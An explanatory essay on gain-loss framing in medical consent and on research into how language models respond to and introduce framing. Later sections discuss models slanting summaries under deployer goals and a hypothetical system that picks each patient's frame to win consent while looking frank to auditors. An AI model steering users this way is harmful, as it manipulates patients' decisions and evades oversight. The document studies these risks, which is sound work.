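Patients are often less likely to hear both frames. The doctor may be the only person who describes the operation before her patient signs the form, so the patient hears the other frame only if she provides it. A second opinion would help only if the other doctor described the risk differently. In a hospital where everyone gives survival rates, the patient might hear the same description twice and take the repetition as confirmation that the operation is safe.

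In Druckman's experiment, people encountered complete versions of a problem or other people who had thought about it differently, so a doctor who states both rates isn't quite reproducing it. She could come closer by describing the operation as a surgeon who recommended it would, and then as a surgeon who advised against it would. That takes longer than stating a second rate, but it gives the patient something to weigh besides the numbers.

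### When a fairer wording is cheap

Chwang accepts that doctors can't eliminate every framing effect, but says this doesn't excuse exploiting them. Doctors also can't tell patients everything relevant to a treatment. Patients can consent to a drug without learning its chemistry, but doctors still have to disclose the most important facts. In the same way, Chwang thinks, doctors should deal with the most important framing effects.

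The doctor can therefore compare the sentences available to her without finding a perfectly neutral one, and she should still avoid the more misleading ones. Compared with "90% survive", the sentence "90 survive and 10 die" leaves less room for a false belief about the risk and tells the patient both outcomes. It probably also influences his choice less, if DeKay's results carry over to medicine. The one-sided sentence is hardly fairer just because it may be more customary.

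The doctor had to say something, but she could have added "and 10 die" in about a second. Yeo's argument from how little effort a better wording takes applies at least as well to a doctor who knows that her words sway people. Even a partly neutral wording is enough to defeat her defence, which depends on her having had to choose between pushes of about the same strength.

How much we should blame her depends on why she didn't use the fairer sentence. If it never occurred to her, she was careless at most. If she rejected it because fewer patients would agree, she was relying on their response to a one-sided description and can't claim she had no alternative. One test is to ask whether she would mind adding the death rate. If she would mind only because it takes longer, she could print it on the form. If she would mind because the patient might then refuse, she is using the one-sided description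 to get his consent.

That makes her blameworthy, but it doesn't prove that she tricked him, since there may be nothing wrong with his state of mind.

She might also have a good reason for a one-sided sentence. In an emergency there may be no time for more, and some patients ask for a single number. The patient who keeps picturing his uncle's death on the operating table may need to hear about the survivors. But she could tell even him "90 survive and 10 die", which mentions the survivors first and still includes the deaths.

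## How the wording of a question changes an AI system's advice

A patient who wants a second opinion might repeat his doctor's statement that 90% of patients survive an operation to a chatbot and ask whether he should have it. He then passes on her framing as well as her figure. The system may recommend the operation partly because he wrote "90% survive", and it might have hesitated if he had written "10% die". He would probably take the answer as an independent judgment of the facts, and he can't notice the effect of the wording because he sees the answer to only one version of the question.

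Chatbots run on large language models, AI systems trained on vast amounts of text to produce more of it. In 2026 several research groups tested whether frames like these change what the models choose or recommend. Their results seem to conflict, mostly because the groups gave the models different tasks.

### The same probability, worded two ways

Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, ran the test closest to the patient's case. They wrote 240 scenarios in which a user faces a serious decision about health, money, education or work, or a legal dispute. In one, the user is considering a treatment his doctor recommended for a chronic condition. The gain version says there is a 60% chance it will lead to a positive health outcome, and the loss version says there is a 40% chance it will not. A third version, meant to be neutral, gives the estimated probability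 of a positive outcome. All three end with "What should I do?" They wrote each version with the chance of success at 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, for a total of 2,880 prompts.

Seven models answered each prompt without seeing the other versions. They had to recommend "yes", "no" or "uncertain", and rate how risky the action was from 1 to 5. In 32.4% of the 6,644 complete groups, the recommendation differed between the gain and loss wordings. But it switched between "yes" and "no" in only 0.63% of groups. Nearly all the other changes were to or from "uncertain".

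The loss wording mostly moved answers toward "no". In 1,301 groups, a model was uncertain after the gain wording and said "no" after the loss wording, and in another 681 it went from "yes" to "uncertain". Together these make up 92% of all the changes. Three people rated a sample of the answers without knowing which wording had produced them, and they also found that answers to the loss wording made the action sound riskier.

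GPT-4o-mini, a small and fairly old model, changed its recommendation in 63% of groups. The other six models averaged about 27%, ranging from 22% for Qwen3-VL-235B to 33% for GPT-5. The overall figure is therefore higher partly because it includes one unusually sensitive model.

Language models can also give different answers to the same prompt. To measure this, Zhang and colleagues rewrote 32 of the scenarios in a conversational style and gave each version to three of the models three times. Answers disagreed in 7.1% of comparisons within the same version and 34.3% of comparisons between opposite versions, so chance accounts for only a small part of the effect. The rate for opposite versions also varied by model. It was 57% for GPT-4o-mini, 32% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 14% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

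### Putting the probabilities in a standard form

Zhang and colleagues then tried a remedy they call probability canonicalization, which replaces the user's one-sided sentence with one that gives both probabilities. Whether the user wrote about a 60% chance of success or a 40% chance of failure, the model receives "The probability that it will lead to a positive outcome is 60%", followed by the 40% probability that it will not. With this change, the rate at which recommendations differed fell from 34.2% to 6.7%.

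The drop doesn't show that the models had become any better at ignoring the framing. Both versions of the question turn into the same sentence, and the rest of the prompt was already the same, so the researchers were comparing answers to identical prompts. Those answers could differ only by chance, and 6.7% is about what chance produces. The result does confirm that the probability sentence caused the original difference.

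In a harder test, the models still read the one-sided sentence but were told to work out both probabilities and ignore the positive or negative phrasing. The rate fell only to 22.8%. Other attempts to correct models by instruction have had mixed results. In *DeFrame*, Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026) had models consider the opposite wording of a question before revising their answers, which greatly reduced the effect of framing on tests of social stereotyping. In *Framing Matters*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that simple instructions made models more sensitive to framing, though their frames changed the emphasis or vividness of a story rather than the wording of a probability.

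Canonicalization still makes sense as engineering. Two users with the same odds would get the same advice, and the standard sentence is a two-sided frame, which is fairer than either half alone. But the sentence always mentions success first. If the order affects a model, everyone's advice will be biased in the same direction, and comparing users with each other won't reveal the bias. A working system would also have to find the probability in whatever the user wrote, whereas Zhang and colleagues had marked where it was in advance.

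### What reasoning models were tested on

*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) compares reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, with conversational models, which usually answer directly. The researchers gave 20 models and 360 people in the United States choices between pairs of gambles or sure payments. The reasoning models nearly always chose the option with the higher average payoff, and Ge and colleagues report that gain-loss framing made little difference to them. The conversational models' choices depended on the framing, the order of the options and whether the models had to explain their choice.

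The difference between conversational and reasoning models seems to come from training in mathematical reasoning. The ordinary version of one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, behaved like a conversational model, while its mathematical version behaved like a reasoning model. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) supports this explanation, because a model's choices followed the average payoffs much more closely when researchers switched on its thinking.

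However, Ge and colleagues' "gain" and "loss" versions describe different outcomes. In one pair, the model chooses between an 80% chance of winning $5,000 and a certain gain of $3,500. In the loss version, it chooses between an 80% chance of losing $5,000 and a certain loss of $3,500. Someone facing the loss version is worse off, however the choices are worded. The same is true of Tversky and Kahneman's choices about winning $240 or losing $750, but not of their disease problem, where both versions describe the same outcomes.

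The scoring makes this clearer. If *g* is the share of answers that pick a given option when the amounts are gains, and *l* is the share that pick it when they are losses, the consistency score for the pair is

1 − |g − (1 − l)|

A model scores highest if it reverses its choice when gains become losses.

| Type of chooser | $5,000 at 80%, or $3,500 for sure | The same amounts as losses | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
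| Maximises the average payoff | Gamble | Sure loss | 1 |
| Plays safe with gains and gambles with losses | Sure gain | Gamble | 1 |
| Always takes the sure option | Sure gain | Sure loss | 0 |

The first chooser reverses because the gamble is worth $4,000 on average as a gain and costs $4,000 on average as a loss. The second, who shows the pattern that prospect theory describes, also gets the top score of 1, as would a group of people who split evenly both times. This may be why Ge and colleagues were surprised to find that people were less affected by framing than the conversational models. A model that always picked the first option would score 0, and the order of the options did strongly influence the conversational models.

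The experiment is good evidence that reasoning models calculate payoffs. It says little about whether they would treat "90% survive" and "10% die" alike.

### Disasters and information cards

Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, used equivalent descriptions, with a gain version and a loss version of each scenario. The scenarios resemble the disease problem, with 600 people, 600 hectares, 600 pieces of equipment or a $600,000 fund at risk. A safe option keeps a third of the total, and a risky one keeps either everything or nothing. All six models answered without a reasoning step.

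The models could also read more before choosing. Each scenario had seven cards on topics such as cost, timing and the worst case, and a model could open up to two, three or four of them, or none. The table shows how many percentage points more often the models chose the safe option under gain wording than under loss wording.

| Model | No cards | Up to 2 cards | Up to 3 cards | Up to 4 cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
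| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 11 | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 41 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 17 | 9 | 7 |
| Qwen3 235B | 69 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 | 44 | 28 | 32 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60 | 36 | 59 | 66 |

Without cards, every model showed a large framing effect in the direction usually seen in humans. With cards, the effect was smaller in 17 of 18 cases, but for GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3 it grew again when the card limit rose from two to four.

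The experiment does not establish that better-informed models depend less on wording, because the cards introduced three other possible explanations. Most of the details on the cards counted against the gamble, so they could have pushed the models towards the safe option under both wordings. The cards also described outcomes both as kept and as lost, which makes them partly a two-sided frame. Finally, models with cards answered in two steps instead of one. Chandramouli and Gernand acknowledge all three problems. To separate them, someone would have to run the experiment with cards that favour neither option.

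### Why the results differ

Whether a model reasons cannot by itself explain why the three studies differ. Gemini 2.5 Pro was one of the reasoning models that seemed immune to framing in Ge and colleagues' experiment, yet it changed its recommendation in 33% of Zhang and colleagues' groups. GPT-5, another reasoning model, had almost the same rate.

The differences between the tasks explain more, because skill at arithmetic can't remove a frame's influence when arithmetic doesn't decide the question. Ge and colleagues gave the models a problem with a right answer, since one option always had the higher average payoff. In the disease problem neither option does, so a model that works this out still has to choose on some other ground. Zhang and colleagues' questions offer even less to calculate with. A 60% chance that a treatment will help doesn't settle whether to have it, because the user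 hasn't said how bad failure would be or what else he could do.

The answer options also matter. Zhang and colleagues let a model say "uncertain", and almost all the changes they found involved that answer. If the models had been forced to say "yes" or "no", some of these changes would have disappeared and others would have become full reversals, but we can't tell from the data how many of each there would have been. Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026), in *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, show how much a forced choice can hide. They tested Jev, a model that returns a probability for each option as well as a choice. In the disease problem, it chose the sure programme 100% of the time under the gain wording and 97% under the loss wording, but the probability it gave to the gamble was 34 points higher under the loss wording. In an edited version of the problem, it always chose the sure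 option, but the probability it gave to the gamble was 11 points lower under the loss wording.

A famous problem may also be a poor test, because it is probably in the models' training data. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, gave the disease problem to gpt-oss-120B, OpenAI's open-weight reasoning model. When the prompt presented the problem as a routine task, the model almost always took the sure option, and the wording shifted its choices by only two points. When the prompt said that this was a framing study, the shift was 62 points. With an invented scenario in place of the disease, it was 79 points. The model apparently produces the textbook framing effect when it is told that it is in a framing study. Bose used only one scenario of each kind, but the routine-task result is the best sign so far that a reasoning model can resist equivalent framing in a risky choice.

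Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, found no such benefit. He gave seven models 30 management scenarios, five of them about framing, and compared reasoning models with similar models that answer directly. Across six kinds of bias, the reasoning models did no better, and longer thinking didn't reliably help. On the framing scenarios, all seven models shifted in the opposite direction to people. Kraishan can't explain why his results differ from earlier ones on the same benchmark, and five scenarios are too few to settle it. The models also didn't think for long. GPT-5.1, for example, averaged fewer than 120 tokens (roughly, word fragments) per question.

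None of these experiments included the strongest models available in December 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4. The newest models in Zhang and colleagues' comparison were Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, and Chandramouli and Gernand tested no Anthropic models. Newer models may well do better, but their skill at mathematics isn't a good reason to expect it, given how GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered questions that couldn't be settled mathematically.

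Other recent studies change more than the frame. In *This Treatment Works, Right?*, Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave eight models the same medical trial reports and asked, for example, whether a treatment is safe or whether it is dangerous. Two answers to the same positive question agreed about the evidence 76% of the time, and answers to opposite questions agreed 72% of the time. *FramingQA* (2026) tests questions that suggest a right or wrong answer. Asking whether a treatment is dangerous is different from asking whether it is safe, and a question that contains a mistake gives the model false information. Neither study therefore shows how a model responds to two true and equivalent descriptions.

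### Whether the shift is an error

If the two wordings are information equivalent, they should get the same advice. But a speaker's choice of frame often reveals something about the speaker, as Sher and McKenzie showed with cups and dice. Suppose a man is thinking of putting $8,000 of his $20,000 savings into a friend's company. If he writes that there is a 40% chance it won't pay off, he may be worried about losing the money. Zhang and colleagues rarely specify what the user cares about in their scenarios, so even a faint hint can help. They accept that some variation in advice may be justified when the user's preferences are unclear.

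A user's wording could be a strong hint about whether they are worried about failure. If half of all users were worried, and they mentioned the chance of failure three times as often as the rest, an adviser who heard a user mention it should think it 75% likely that the user was worried. The adviser could then reasonably say "it depends" to that user and "yes" to one who mentioned the chance of success.

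Models may pick up hints of this kind. *They Infer What You Meant* (2026) reports that researchers could tell from a model's internal activity whether a user wanted praise or criticism, even when the user had mentioned only that the work was a birthday present or for a portfolio. The link between this internal signal and the model's replies was weaker. Mentioning a portfolio is also a much clearer hint than choosing "60% will" over "40% won't".

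Some evidence suggests that the models in Zhang and colleagues' experiment weren't responding to worry. Someone who dwells on a 20% chance of failure seems more anxious than someone who dwells on an 80% chance, so if the models were responding to anxiety, one might expect the loss wording to raise their risk ratings most when success was likely. Instead, it raised them by 0.54 points when the chance of success was 20% and by only 0.11 points when it was 80%. This is a weak test, because a model may have little reason to call a promising action risky, whoever is asking.

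Even if the models detect worry, saying "no" more often is a strange response to it. Suppose the patient who keeps picturing his uncle's death writes "10% die". If the chatbot then becomes more doubtful about the operation, it confirms an exaggerated fear that a good adviser would have helped him examine. Another patient's worry might be a sound reason to refuse. An adviser who notices worry still has to find out which kind it is, and the obvious way is to ask. If she silently changes her recommendation instead, the patient can't correct her if she has misread him.

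The wording may also not be the user's own. If a patient copies "90% survive" from his doctor, the phrase is some evidence of the doctor's attitude to the operation but very little evidence of his. The chatbot might mistake the phrase for a sign that he is hopeful, or the word "survive" might simply make its answer more favourable, so that he gets his doctor's frame back as a second opinion. Either way, he is likely to believe, wrongly, that two advisers reached the same view independently.

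### An experiment to tell the two apart

A researcher could test whether a model is responding to a user's worry or only to the wording. Each scenario would appear in both frames, as in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, with one added sentence that varies who chose the wording or how the user feels.

| Added sentence | Gap between frames if the model infers worry | Gap if it only reacts to the words |
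|---|---|---|
| The user chose the wording himself | Large | Large |
| The user copied it from a leaflet | Small | Large |
| A computer picked it at random from two equivalent sentences | None | Large |
| The user says exactly how worried he is about failure | None, or nearly none | Large |

A real model might both react to the words themselves and infer something about the user from them. If the gap were 30 points when the user chose the words and 20 points when they were picked at random, sensitivity to words would account for about 20 points, and an inference about the user for at most the other 10. The 20 points would be an error, because the model had been told that the wording meant nothing.

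The experiment would need many versions of each sentence. *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference* illustrates why.

In that 2024 paper, a researcher added the word "only" before the price of a flight, which made one model more likely to choose the cheaper flight. The researcher then repeated the test with 1,024 wordings of the same question. Adding "only" raised the probability of choosing the cheaper flight in 347 of them, lowered it in 429 and made no difference in the rest. A test of just one wording could therefore have shown an effect in either direction.

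To find out how much users' wording reveals, researchers could also ask people who face such decisions to describe them in their own words, and separately measure how worried they are about failure. *Social Meaning in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that listeners judge a speaker's words against the available alternatives, so the researchers should record whether each person had seen the odds stated both ways. If the wording predicted worry only slightly, a model that changed its advice in a third of cases would be changing it too often, even for users who chose their own words.

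The models in this experiment should be allowed to ask a question before they recommend anything. Zhang and colleagues required an immediate recommendation, so a model that detected worry could do little except change its answer or mention the worry in its explanation. The result would also help decide whether to rewrite users' probabilities in a standard form. Rewriting loses nothing if the original wording reveals nothing about the user, but if the wording reveals worry, a system that sees only the rewritten sentence would have to ask the user what he is afraid of.

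## When an AI system chooses the frame

A patient who asks a chatbot to summarise a document leaves the wording to the system. Suppose a hospital's report says "10 of 100 patients died", and the chatbot's summary says "90% survived". A doctor who says "90% survive" may have picked those words for their effect. Perhaps nobody picked the chatbot's words, but they could affect the patient's decision just as much.

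### What the two readers would infer

Readers of the report and readers of the summary can both work out that a tenth of the patients died, but they may still form different impressions of the operation.

| Question | Reader of "10 of 100 patients died" | Reader of "90% survived" |
|---|---|---|
| How many died? | 10 in 100 | 10 in 100, or perhaps fewer if he hears a minimum |
| How precise is the rate? | Not very, with only 100 patients | He can't tell |
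| Is the rate unusual? | Perhaps more deaths than usual | Perhaps more survivors than usual |

"90% survived" is not quite an equivalent rewording because it leaves out the number of patients, which readers need to judge how precise the rate is. This is a loss of information, not a framing effect. Ten deaths among 100 patients are compatible with an underlying death rate of about 6% to 17%. With 1,000 deaths among 10,000 patients, the range would be about 9.4% to 10.6%. "90 of 100 patients survived" would have been equivalent because it keeps the number of patients.

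The last row concerns what the wording reveals. Suppose, using invented figures, that people who write such reports mention deaths 80% of the time when the death rate is above normal and 30% of the time when it isn't. A reader who starts out thinking the two cases equally likely should be 73% confident that the rate is above normal after reading "died". If he instead reads "survived" in the summary and takes it to be the hospital's own word, he will be only 22% confident. The summary has replaced the hospital's hint that the operation was unusually dangerous with a hint that it was unusually safe.

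### How often summaries change the framing

Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, found that AI summaries changed the framing of their source in 26.42% of cases, averaged across the models tested. They measured framing as sentiment. A language model labelled each source and each summary as positive, neutral or negative, and they counted a change whenever the two labels differed.

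*How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of this work, tested four models on 1,000 news interviews and 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics. The models changed the framing in an average of 21.86% of cases. On the reviews, the rate ranged from 14.5% for Llama-3-8B to 34.5% for Phi-3-mini, and on the interviews from 21.9% to 26.2%. Most changes were to or from neutral. In the reviews, the most common change was from positive to neutral, so the models tended to tone down praise. In the interviews, most changes were from neutral to negative or the reverse.

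A summary can get a different sentiment label from its source without distorting it. In one example, a customer likes a tablet's apps and price but finds the storage too small and returns it. The labelling model classed the review as neutral and GPT-3.5-turbo's summary as negative. The summary seems fair enough, since it mentions the apps and the customer did return the tablet. Some label changes may also be errors. If the labelling model mislabelled one text in ten at random, a source and a summary with the same sentiment would get different labels almost 19% of the time.

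Alessa and colleagues tried 18 remedies, some of them aimed at other faults, and these did little to reduce framing bias. The most effective one for Llama-3-8B on the product reviews lowered the rate from 14.5% to 13.6%, but it also made the model's summaries focus on the beginning of the review much more often. Telling the model to avoid framing bias raised the rate slightly on reviews and lowered it slightly on interviews. The most effective remedy worked by making negative words less likely. That would be a bad way to treat a report of deaths, because it would push the model towards "survived".

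By contrast, *Soft Deception by Design*, a presentation hosted by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), reports that AI summaries of hotel reviews were more positive than the reviews themselves. The gap was largest for hotels with low ratings and for hotels with few reviews.

*Frame In, Frame Out* (Pastorino and Moosavi, 2025) uses a broader definition of framing, which covers selective emphasis, evaluative words and blame. Pastorino and Moosavi analysed 15,499 summaries of BBC articles from 27 systems. In one example, the human summary lists the unexpected meats that a study had found in South African burgers and sausages, while the system's summary describes a growing scandal. A jury of three language models classified each summary as framed or not, and Pastorino and Moosavi adjusted the results using 320 summaries that experts had judged. Human writers framed about 53% of their summaries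 of political news and 31% of those on health and science. Many of the larger models, a group that includes GPT-4 and Claude, exceeded both rates. Systems trained specifically on these articles and their human summaries framed less. These rates can't show how often a system changed an article's frame, because the comparison is with human summaries and not with the articles. A faithful summary of a slanted article would count as framed.

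Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026), in *JANUS*, came closer to the patient's case by keeping the facts fixed. They wrote 160 scenarios in which someone faces a decision, each with three facts in favour and three against. Twelve models, counting versions with and without extended reasoning separately, summarised the facts once under a neutral instruction and once under an instruction that gave the model a role in an institution and a goal, such as increasing enrolment, but did not specify how to pursue it.

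The models almost never left anything out. They included 99.6% of the unfavourable facts under the neutral instruction and 98.5% under the goal. But the goal changed the order of the facts and their wording. Of the nine possible pairings of three favourable facts with three unfavourable ones, about one more per summary put the favourable fact first. The change in wording was equivalent to making one fact in five sound better for the institution. For example, a model might describe a maximum cost of $8,900 as "just $8,900". All 12 models shifted their wording significantly, DeepSeek v4 with reasoning the most and GPT-5.4 Mini the least. Neither size nor reasoning reliably reduced the distortion. Most models showed almost no distortion in legal scenarios, which suggests that models can keep to a cautious style when the setting calls for it.

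None of these studies counted how often a model replaces a death rate with the matching survival rate. A summary can change the sentiment by leaving something out, and the word "just" adds a comment to the number. Strictly equivalent swaps could therefore be much rarer or much more common than one in four. It wouldn't be hard to give models a few hundred trial reports that state only deaths and count the summaries that state only survivors.

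### What people do after reading AI-framed text

Alessa and colleagues also tested whether people respond to changed framing. According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, 70 people read either original product reviews or AI summaries of them. They said they would buy the product in 84% of cases after reading a summary and in 52% after reading a review. That is a difference of 32 percentage points, or a relative increase of about 62%, though the university describes it as "32% more likely".

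The researchers had picked summaries with extreme changes, such as from negative to positive. In their earlier version, no model made that change in more than 2.2% of product reviews. The experiment shows, as one would expect, that a summary that turns a complaint into praise can sell a product. An ordinary summary is more likely to tone praise down, so it might have the opposite effect.

In a larger experiment, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025, *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*) showed 2,004 people mock search results pages about debated health topics. The pages had an AI summary that stressed benefits, one that stressed harms, or no summary. Summaries that stressed benefits made attitudes more favorable and those that stressed harms made them less favorable, each by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Only the summaries about harms clearly changed what people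 said they would do or which policies they would support. Summaries about benefits had more influence on the attitudes of people who knew little about the topic or who trusted AI. This is emphasis framing, because the two kinds of summary contained different facts.

In *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models*, Cheng, Chan and colleagues (2026) asked 162 people who reported medical training or clinical experience to answer questions from the US medical licensing examination, read an AI system's analysis and then revise their answers if they wished. The analyses raised overall accuracy from 45.7% to 57.5%, but on average across models, people changed a right answer to a wrong one in 2.81% of cases.

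Cheng and colleagues attribute some of these harmful changes to wording. One participant abandoned a correct answer because the analysis had emphasized that earwax might be hiding hearing loss, even though the patient heard well. The participant may have been misled by the argument itself rather than by its wording. The study can't distinguish between these explanations because no participant read a reworded version of the argument.

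In another test, Cheng and colleagues did hold the information fixed, but they simulated the readers. They prompted one language model to answer both as a rational reader and as a reader with human biases, and compared the answers. The two simulated readers disagreed on 1.1% of questions when GPT-5.1 had worded the information and on 16% when a small Llama-based model had. Answers from a model told to be biased are weak evidence about patients. The paper also illustrates how easily people lose track of equivalence. Its opening example treats "70% of patients improve" and "30% of patients experience adverse effects" as the same data, but a patient can both improve and experience adverse effects.

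*Stability Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026) reports a more reassuring result. People made 2,400 judgments about whether claims were accurate. Some claims appeared in their original form, and others in generated versions that sounded, for example, emotional or authoritative. The style affected how often people accepted false claims but had no reliable effect on how often they accepted true ones. However, the patient could believe the survival rate under either wording and still decide differently depending on which one he heard.

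None of these experiments covers the patient's case, because none gave people two equivalent AI-written sentences and compared their choices. The older research on framing makes an effect likely, since a word like "survived" means the same thing whoever writes it. But part of that effect may come from people taking the word as a recommendation, and it isn't obvious that they take a chatbot's words that way.

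### Whether somebody has to intend the effect

Noggle's early version of the trickery account judges a manipulator by what he is trying to do. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) points out that this standard is hard to apply to AI systems, which people generally think have no intentions. Someone may also use a system to produce manipulative text without meaning to trick anybody. The trickery account can't readily classify such cases as manipulation, although unintended influence may turn out to be more dangerous than deliberate influence.

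Some writers still require intention. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), written before the text of the law was final, proposed defining AI deception as an intentional act by the system that aims to distort a user's understanding, preferences or behaviour in a way likely to cause significant harm. Under that definition, the summary does not count as deception unless someone can show that the system had such an aim, and it is hard to see what evidence would show that.

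*Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) drops the requirement and counts as deception any output that manipulates people by giving them false beliefs. It concedes that this is broader than the ordinary meaning, and that one might prefer to call the accidental cases "misleading output", but argues that accidental falsehoods still matter, for instance because they pollute sources of information. That is a good reason to study them, but it doesn't justify calling them deception. The definition also covers only beliefs, so it wouldn't apply to a patient who knows the risk but is too calm about it.

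*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) takes another approach, which considers who gains. Under this approach, an assistant manipulates users if it undermines their reasoning in a way they can't see and one could reasonably expect the outcome to favour the system, its designers or a third party, whether or not the developers intend this. If "90% survived" does undermine a patient's reasoning, it could be manipulation when it comes from the chatbot of a hospital that earns money from each operation, but not when it comes from a charity's chatbot. This difference is a sensible guide to whom to suspect, but it doesn't help the charity's patient, whose state of mind may be just as faulty.

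Consumer law has a test for deception that doesn't depend on intention. According to *Soft Deception by Design*, the FTC considers a practice deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something material to a decision. The patient's summary is certainly material. It misleads if reasonable readers draw a false conclusion from it, such as that the hospital thought the survival rate was good. A frame that only made them less afraid would probably not count as deceptive.

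*The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) asks how we should evaluate misleading output when no identifiable human intention accounts for it. As with the doctor, the patient's state of mind can be faulty without anyone having tricked him, because a trick requires a person who aimed at the effect or disregarded it. If an AI summary reads "90% survived" by accident, the case resembles that of the colleague who gives survival rates out of habit. Nobody tricked the patient, though the summary can leave him in a bad position to decide, and somebody could perhaps have prevented that.

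The comparison with habit no longer holds once the developer knows what the system does. Suppose the developer's tests show that the system's summaries report survivors where the source reported deaths, and that patients then agree to more operations. If the developer leaves the system as it is because hospitals like the result, the developer is exploiting the patients' response much as the strategic doctor does.

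Training can also produce a frame that nobody thought of. Suppose a developer rewards a model whenever a patient agrees to an operation. If patients agree more often when the model says "survive" than when it says "die", training will make it say "survive" more often, even if no one at the company has considered the wording. This training selects sentences for their effect rather than for the reasons they give, which was the original complaint against the doctor. Klenk defines manipulation as influence that disregards whether it reveals reasons to people, and that definition fits this developer well.

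A deployer's aim should count too. The institutions in Giannouris and colleagues' scenarios wanted more enrolment or uptake and left the method to the model, like a hospital manager who tells doctors to get more patients to agree and never asks how. If a doctor then starts saying "survive", she shares the blame for that choice. With a chatbot, there is no doctor to share it. A goal is not an instruction to mislead, since a system could pursue it by recommending the operation openly and stating the risks fairly. But all 12 models shifted their wording when they received a goal, so a manager who knows this should expect it to happen.

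### Whether the wording is a hint

The doctor's choice of "survive" was evidence of her opinion, so her patient could learn something from it. A chatbot's choice could also carry information. The chatbot may be repeating the hospital's word, or following a habit the model picked up from human writing, in which people tend to mention deaths when there are more of them than usual. The choice may also reflect what the deployer wants, or the user's own wording, since Zhang and colleagues found that a model's advice changes with it. A reader who sees only "survived" can't tell which of these explains the choice.

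If a system sometimes changes the frame at random, the hint weakens but doesn't disappear. Suppose the system keeps the frame chosen by the invented report writers three-quarters of the time and swaps it otherwise. Reading "died" should now make someone 62% confident that the death rate is above normal, instead of 73%, and reading "survived" should make them 37% confident, instead of 22%. A reader who assumes the hospital chose the word will be overconfident whichever word appears.

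Researchers could check for the habit by adapting McKenzie and Nelson's study of how people describe treatments. They would tell a model that a treatment kills 10% of patients, give the usual death rate as 3% in some prompts and 30% in others, and ask it to describe the treatment. If the model mentioned deaths more often when the usual rate was 3%, its wording would be evidence of how the treatment compares, and a reader who took it that way wouldn't be making a mistake.

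A reader who hears a recommendation is on weaker ground. Levy's defence of frames as advice depends on there being an adviser, such as a surgeon who has considered the operation and thinks it worth having. A system that has only summarised a report hasn't considered whether this patient should have it. Yet people may defer to it anyway. When Cheng and colleagues sorted their participants' written explanations, 58.9% of those they could classify involved deferring to the AI analysis as a reliable or expert source. (The participants were reading explicit analyses of exam questions, so they had more reason to defer than someone who notices the word "survived".)

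Deployers can also steer a model's framing without telling its users, a practice that *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (2026) examines. In Leong and McKenzie's game, guessers stopped relying on frames once they knew that the messenger gained from misleading them. Users can't protect themselves this way against an instruction they don't know about. They may blame the model for a slant that the deployer introduced, or trust the wording because the model's developer seems to have no stake in their decision.

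### The same frame for millions, or a different one for each reader

A developer's choice of words could influence many more people than a doctor's, because it could affect everyone who uses the system. If a million people faced the lung cancer choice and responded like the participants in the 1982 experiment, switching from mortality to survival figures would change about 260,000 decisions. This is only an illustration, but an effect a tenth as large would still change 26,000 decisions.

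A company with millions of users also has less excuse than a doctor for not knowing how its wording affects people. A doctor may see too few patients to notice that more of them agree when she says "survive", but the company can measure the effect in an afternoon. It also cannot justify giving everyone the same sentence by saying that it corrects their fear, because people's fears differ. A patient who wants a second opinion may get the same frame again if his doctor and his friends consult the same system. On the other hand, a developer that improves its wording improves it for all users at once, which no training course for doctors could do.

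Adapting the frame to each reader creates a different problem. Suppose 100 patients fall into four groups, with numbers chosen to match the totals in the lung cancer experiment.

| Patients | After "90% survived" | After "10% died" |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | Agree | Agree |
| 32 | Agree | Refuse |
| 6 | Refuse | Agree |
| 12 | Refuse | Refuse |

A system that used one of two true sentences reporting the same risk for everyone would get 82 or 56 patients to agree, depending on the sentence. If it knew which group each patient belonged to, it could choose the sentence for each patient and get 88 to agree, or only 50 if its owner preferred refusals.

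Such a system would be hard to catch. To get 88 agreements, it has to use "survived" only with the 32 patients who would otherwise decline. It could tell the other 68 that 10% died, and an auditor who counted the sentences would conclude that it was unusually frank about deaths. To find the steering, the auditor would have to compare what each patient read with what that patient would have done after reading the alternative.

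No real system could sort patients this well. But *The Invisible Editorial Layer* cites randomised experiments by Salvi and colleagues in which personalised conversations with a language model changed people's beliefs. In a conversation, a model can adapt its arguments as well as its wording, so those results don't show how much adapting the frame alone would achieve.

Adapting the frame could also help people. The patient who keeps picturing his uncle's death may need to hear about the survivors, and a system with information about the uncle could mention them first, as a thoughtful doctor would. To justify this, the system's designers would need evidence that his fear is excessive, just as a doctor would, and they should be willing to let him see that the system chose the wording for him. A system that uses whichever frame gets his agreement meets neither condition.

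### The designer's options

The simplest rule is to keep the source's frame, so that a report of deaths stays a report of deaths. The patient then receives the hospital's hint and attributes the wording to the right people. Liscio, Lorandi and Murukannaiah (2025), in *News is More than a Collection of Facts*, tested a similar rule for moral language in the news by asking models to keep the words journalists had used to convey approval or condemnation. Given a list of such words from a trained classifier, Llama-3-70B kept an average of 8.75 per summary, compared with 5.85 when it was simply told to summarise, and the quality of the summaries hardly changed. Crowd workers noticed only a small improvement, even when the list came from human annotators (3.33 on a five-point scale, up from 3.15).

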